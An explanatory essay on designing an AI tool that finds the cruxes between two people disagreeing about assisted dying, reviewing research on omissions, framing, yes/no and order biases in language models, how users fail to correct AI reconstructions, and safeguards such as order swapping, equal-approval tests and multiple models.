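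Summaries can also leave out unusual reasons. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summaries of 1,000 people's opinions about US tariffs. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person. People who thought they held a minority view scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest. Opinions that software identified as unusual among people on the same side scored about 0.03 lower on average. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps weren't just noise. The gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, but they suggest that if most opponents of the bill talk about pressure and Ben is one of the few who talk about (d), a summary of their views could give him the majority's reason.

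None of these studies tested moral arguments broken down into premises. They give a developer good reason to measure errors separately for each side, but they don't show which side of the assisted dying debate the errors would disadvantage.

### Asking people to correct the map

Showing Ben the map would let him correct it, and he knows more about his own view than any model does, but he may not use the opportunity. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interview people and then deliberate on their behalf. Users can edit anything their agent writes, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted opinions, only eight had ever revised one.

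The agents' opinions give some reason to doubt that the other 83 were satisfied. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without a fresh interview began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions written after an interview on the topic were less alike. Low and colleagues suggest that the model's view of a topic may be replacing the user's, though similar wording doesn't prove it.

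People also make few corrections when explicitly asked to. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults stated their views on political issues. An AI model wrote a paragraph for each view, and the participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than when the same people wrote alone. Most participants disliked the idea of AI doing this, but warning a new group about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited.

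Participants may not notice when a statement reverses their view. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on a clipboard. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. When the experimenters asked people to read out and explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. People missed 31% of the reversals even when their original rating was at the end of the scale.

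A later study, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, reports evidence from behaviour and pupil size that people covertly detect such switches. That would make the results less alarming as a finding about moral beliefs, but it wouldn't help a tool much, because a tool can correct only what Ben reports. The tool also can't rely on his sense of control. *Reactive Writers*, a 2026 interview study of 19 people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, found that they kept a strong sense of control while accepting suggestions that introduced new topics and framings.

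So asking Ben "Is this right?" is a weak check on the map. A better check is to have him answer test cases, like those for his unstated premise, before he sees the map. If the map doesn't predict one of his answers, something in it is wrong. The tool could also warn him that it might plant an error in the map, and then plant an obvious one. If he approves the map without noticing the error, his approval is weak evidence that the rest is right.

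When Ben makes a correction, the tool should ask whether it misunderstood him or he changed his mind. Habermolt doesn't record this difference, but Ana and Ben need to know it, because a change of mind about a premise may be just what they were hoping to find. The tool should also recalculate every crux that relied on the old premise. Habermolt applies corrections to a user's profile only to future contributions.

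### Comparing several reconstructions

Because their graphs varied, Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several and choosing the most coherent. This could remove some careless mistakes, but the most coherent one isn't necessarily the most faithful. A graph in which all of Ben's reasons concern pressure may look more coherent than one where (d) is separate.

Taking a vote has a different weakness. Suppose a tool reconstructs Ben's argument nine times, and each run independently has a 70% chance of including (d). A majority of the runs will then include it about 90% of the time. But if each run has only a 30% chance, a majority will include it about 10% of the time, so voting makes the omission more likely. The tool would do better to keep every argument that appears in any run and let Ben reject the ones he doesn't hold. Even at 30% per run, at least one of the nine would include (d)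 about 96% of the time.

Using different models may help when their errors differ, as with the left-leaning and right-leaning news summaries, but not when they share an error. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and found no case where two of them significantly distorted readers' impressions in opposite directions.

Ben only needs to answer questions about the differences between runs that affect his cruxes. To find them, the tool could treat each argument or link that appears in only some of the maps as uncertain, then calculate his cruxes with and without it. If nine maps differ in six places but only two of those differences affect his cruxes, he has two questions to answer instead of six.

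### Tying each premise to a quotation

Requiring a quotation for every premise makes it harder for a tool to invent premises. In the TikTok study, NotebookLM, which provides citations, made unsupported statements in 13% of its responses, compared with 40% for each of the other two tools. The tools differed in other ways, so citations may not explain the whole gap.

But Katja Grace's supposed opinion came with a genuine quotation. The tool should therefore keep the passage around each quotation and check separately whether the speaker endorses the claim, rejects it or is only reporting it. When it merges two claims, it should keep both quotations so Ana and Ben can see whether they were talking about the same thing.

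Checking quotations only for the premises the tool has already recorded also can't reveal an omission. The tool should go through everything Ben said as well and show him which remarks are missing from the map. A single sentence about killing would then stand out. If he never stated that premise, the tool has to elicit it with questions.

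## Can wording, selection and order favour one side?

Even if a tool maps Ana's and Ben's views without a mistake, what it tells them has to be short, so it must choose a point from the map, word it and decide whose side comes first. Any of these choices can favour one of them, and comparing the result with their own statements won't reveal this, because nothing in it is false.

For example, a tool could put the same crux in two ways:

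> Should dying people lose the choice of an assisted death because safeguards would miss a few patients under pressure?

> Should the law permit assisted deaths even though safeguards would leave some patients unprotected from pressure?

Both versions are about whether a small number of missed patients is reason enough to keep the ban, but answering "no" supports the bill in the first and opposes it in the second. The first version presents the ban as taking something away from dying people, so the ban needs a justification. The second presents the bill as exposing patients to harm, so the bill needs one. Many undecided people might answer "no" to both.

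### Four choices a tool has to make

The choice of crux matters whenever there is more than one. Take the earlier case where neither Ana nor Ben trusts the safeguards and (d) doesn't come up. A tool could truthfully report any of these:

- Ben would support the bill if he came to trust the safeguards.
- Ben would support the bill if he put autonomy above protection.
- Ana would oppose the bill if she put protection above autonomy.

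Showing the pair only the statement about safeguards makes Ben look like the one with something to learn, while showing them only the statement about Ana calls her priorities into question. A tool that reported only their double crux, the ranking, would hide that good evidence could change Ben's mind.

A single word can also favour one side, and replacing it with a neutral one doesn't always help. Suppose Ben says "killing is wrong" and the tool changes "killing" to "assisted dying" because that sounds less hostile. His reason for opposing assisted dying then becomes "assisted dying is wrong", which looks like a restatement of his verdict.

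The order of two points can also favour one side, though less noticeably. "Ben fears that patients would come under pressure, but the bill has safeguards" makes the safeguards sound like an answer to Ben's fear. Reversing the order makes his fear sound like a reply to the safeguards.

Finally, the tool has to present the crux as a question of fact, a question of value, or both. "Are the safeguards good enough?" combines how many patients they would miss with how many are too many, though it sounds purely factual. Suppose Ana expects them to miss 3 patients in every thousand and would accept up to 10, while Ben expects them to miss 30 and would accept 1. Ben would still oppose the bill if he adopted only Ana's estimate, because 3 is more than 1, or only her limit, because he expects 30. He would have to adopt both to switch sides, whereas Ana would switch if she adopted either of his numbers.

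If the tool labels this a factual dispute, the pair may agree to let research settle it. That is unfair to Ana, because she would change her verdict if a study proved Ben's estimate right, but Ben would keep his even if a study proved hers right. If the tool labels it a value dispute, evidence that could change Ana's mind seems irrelevant. Showing both of them all four numbers would be better.

### Do models' judgments depend on presentation?

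A language model would usually make these choices, and models' moral judgments can change with how someone presents a case. The studies below tested models' moral verdicts, so they don't show how often a reported crux would change. But a tool relies on similar judgments when it predicts, for instance, whether Ben would support the bill if the safeguards worked.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewrites agreed that all 100 kept the core conflict. Four others, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, then judged who was at fault. The researchers also changed the instructions while keeping the post the same.

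| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| Irrelevant details | 7.5% |
| Added self-defence, self-blame or other people's opinions | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Models explained before judging | 22.8% |
| The same instructions in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all | 55.0% |

Irrelevant details had no more effect than chance. But retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and a crux-finding tool makes a similar change when it turns "I've worked on hospice wards" into "Ben has worked on hospice wards". The 55% figure is less certain, because another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66% of the time.

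In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed the narrator. On average, such lines raised blame for the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points. But verdicts that initially blamed nobody changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for those that blamed the other person. People are likely to want help with disagreements like these, where it isn't obvious who is right.

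#### A lean towards "no"

The two versions of the assisted dying crux would also be subject to two biases that Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes their four studies. In the first, four models and 285 people answered 13 moral dilemmas, including one about medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did. They also tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded to reverse what "no" meant.

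404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on everyday dilemmas, the yes–no gap averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. In the problems about helping others, models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

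Omission bias would help Ben, because doing nothing about assisted dying means keeping the ban. A bias towards answering "no" would help Ana with the first wording of the crux and Ben with the second. Both biases may come from the extra training that companies use to turn models into chatbots. When Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1, the chatbot version had both biases and the version without that training had neither.

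*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar lean. In English, replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Labels other than "yes" and "no" can matter too. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

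Those were older models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer ones from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, some of them about assisted dying, in 1.35 million trials. The method compares opposite questions. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the bill when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

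lean towards the bill = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

Both run from −1 to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time when asked whether it approves of the bill, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes the bill. Its lean is 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4, and its pull is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Anyone who asked only the first question would think the model was undecided, and anyone who asked only the second would think it strongly favoured the bill.

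Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average pull of −0.91. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the answer word and −0.21 to the order of the options. Extended reasoning moved the total 0.70 closer to zero. Other models had different mixes of biases, and some had very little pull towards either word, so no standard correction would work for all of them. As with the Reddit posts, the effects were largest where a model was nearly undecided.

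#### Decisive but pliable

Training a model to argue well about morality might seem likely to steady it. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this with a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, and 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism, then compared them in pairs. The training rewarded the arguments it had judged better. Afterwards, the researchers tested it on other moral questions:

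| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a personal problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whichever person told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model became less sensitive to order but slightly more likely to accept the user's framing. The model scored the framing test itself, but a larger model that rescored the same answers also found a rise. Showing the untrained model four worked examples had a larger effect, after which it changed its verdict in only 2.1% of order swaps but accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. The training results come from one small model, so larger ones may respond differently.

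If Ben told a model like this that the question was whether doctors should be free to kill frightened patients, the model might include his description in the crux. It could then report the same loaded crux every time Ana reran it.

### Do these choices affect people?

Experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that a slanted presentation can influence people's views. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and were also more likely to say they held that view.

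Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the position the assistant's suggestions favoured. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved people more than ready-written arguments did.

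A tool that offers Ben draft wordings of his own crux does something similar. But the researchers biased their assistants on purpose, so the experiments show what a one-sided tool could do to Ben's opinion. An ordinary tool would probably do less.

#### Summaries of political material

Summaries are closer to what a crux-finding tool produces. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four debated topics, some with an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position than people who saw no summary. Putting the summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than putting it in the middle, but had no stronger effect on intentions or policy support.

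AI wording can also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets with 41,331 summaries by Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The summaries were broadly accurate, and less politically biased and less negative than the articles. This is encouraging for a tool that has to summarise two angry people, but some negative feeling belongs in the summary, because a calm sentence about "pressure on patients" may leave out the fear that gives Ben's argument its weight.

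In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), rewording partisan headlines made conservatives more receptive to them without making liberals less so. The experiment used few headlines, and the rewording may have changed the meaning of some as well as their slant. The models also overestimated how well their rewording worked, so a tool's claim to have been neutral is weak evidence that it was.

#### Minority views in public consultations

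Selection matters most when a tool summarises hundreds of people. Besides the tariff question described earlier, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested an open-ended question about how AI changes people's lives. Summaries again represented people less well if they thought they held a minority view, but the gap was smaller, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The people who felt they were in a minority and the people with unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10%. One participant gave a rare reason, that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't think of it as a minority view. Views like this are easy to miss because the people who hold them don't know that they need to speak up. Ben could be in the same position if he assumes that the bill's other opponents share (d).

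The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference in that study, but both order and language mattered in European Parliament debates. Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models represented people less faithfully when they spoke a language other than English, and using the Parliament's official English translations didn't solve the problem.

### Why framing is hard to notice

Ben sees one crux in one wording, so he would have to think of other wordings to notice the framing. Most participants in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues were unaware of the assistant's bias. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that explaining the bias to them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes.

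*Reactive Writers* offers a possible explanation, based on interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Writers read the AI's suggestions and decided whether to accept them, in place of some of the work of coming up with ideas. Ben may likewise judge whether the tool's sentence is acceptable without asking himself how he would have put it.

Human mediators also select which points to raise and how to frame them. A mediator who says "so this is really about the safeguards" has chosen a crux, worded it and presented it as factual. It would be unreasonable to expect perfect neutrality from a tool when no mediator achieves it. A tool is also easier to test, because a developer can run the same conversation through it a hundred times with the sides reversed.

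Human mediators lean in different directions, so their influence partly cancels out over many disputes. But if thousands of pairs of people used the same model, it could push all of them the same way.

### Would safeguards work?

#### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard that a developer could measure. Show an answer to people on each side of a debate and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides reach equally. With some invented figures for three wordings of a crux:

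| | Supporters of the bill who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Wording 2 | 70% | 70% |
| Wording 3 | 55% | 55% |

Wordings 1 and 2 have the same average, but only wording 2 treats the sides equally, and it does better than wording 3.

Stray rejects two simpler rules. Requiring AI to be truthful isn't enough, because people can mislead each other using only true facts. Training it never to change anyone's mind would be worse, since a model could meet that goal by hiding good arguments or lying. In a 2024 experiment that Stray describes, talking to several models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. Stray argues that this shift doesn't prove bias by itself, because that depends on whether the models changed people's minds with good arguments or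 by leaving things out.

Maximum equal approval would probably catch the two loaded questions about safeguards, but it could still give a high score to a summary that leaves out people like Ben. If 90% of the bill's opponents care only about pressure and 10% hold (d), a summary that never mentions (d) could win approval from 90% of opponents. If 90% of supporters approved too, the summary would score very well. A developer could reduce this problem by surveying people with different reasons separately.

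Approval from both sides also doesn't show that a sentence identifies the right crux. They may like a vague sentence that names no crux, or a flattering one that names the wrong crux. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for testing the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction, which fairness ratings partly measure. With only two users, there are no percentages to compare, so a developer would have to test typical wordings on larger groups in advance.

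#### Swapping order and wording

A tool can process the same conversation with Ana first and then with Ben first, try several equivalent wordings, and check whether the crux changes. It also needs to rerun the unchanged conversation. If the crux changes in 8% of identical reruns and 20% of swapped ones, the order probably matters. If both rates are 8%, the changes are probably due to chance.

A model can pass this test and still be biased. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, had a pull of only −0.08 in Huang's yes/no test. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and varied both their order and which letter meant agreement, Luna had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In a yes/no test, a pull towards affirming and a pull towards the word "no" can cancel out, in which case swapping the questions reveals neither.

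Swapping also can't detect a slant that stays the same. A tool that always reports the safeguards and never (d) is consistent but still slanted. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that consistency checks would hide a weakness in their trained model, which became more consistent while accepting more of the user's framing.

Letting the model answer in its own words removes some of these biases. Huang had models give a decision in free text and used two other models to classify it. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they agreed 99.3% of the time. But the prompt must include a request for a decision. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a post with no instructions, 21% of the answers contained no verdict. A crux-finding tool could prompt the model to explain what would change Ben's mind, then classify the explanation.

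#### Using several models

Models often give different answers, and comparing them can reveal a choice that a single answer would have hidden. In the Reddit study, pairs of models gave the same verdict in only 63% to 77% of cases. If one model identifies the safeguards as Ben's crux and another identifies his ranking, the tool can show him both.

But models can share a bias. All four models in the work by Cheung and colleagues leaned towards "no", so a vote among them wouldn't have removed the lean. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. For almost every company,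 the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

This doesn't show that models would undervalue (d), because "sanctity" in that survey mostly covers disgust and degradation, as in a scenario where a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. But if models from several companies all rank one of Ben's concerns last, their agreement is a poor reason to leave that concern out.

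#### Letting each side write its own version

Ana and Ben could each write the crux in their own words, and the tool could print both versions. Ben could then use the word "killing" and Ana the word "choice".

People would have to do the writing themselves. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, people rarely edited the AI's paragraph even when it was based on a full paragraph of their own, so writing something first doesn't guarantee that they will keep their own wording when the AI offers a smoother version.

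Self-written versions may also read like campaign slogans, and the better writer would have an advantage. The two versions might also address different questions. To check, the tool can have each person answer both. Suppose Ana wrote the question about dying people losing a choice, and Ben wrote the one about patients left unprotected. If Ana's view doesn't depend on the wording, she should answer "no" to hers and "yes" to his. If she answers "no" to both, the tool should go back to specific numbers by asking how many missed patients she would accept.
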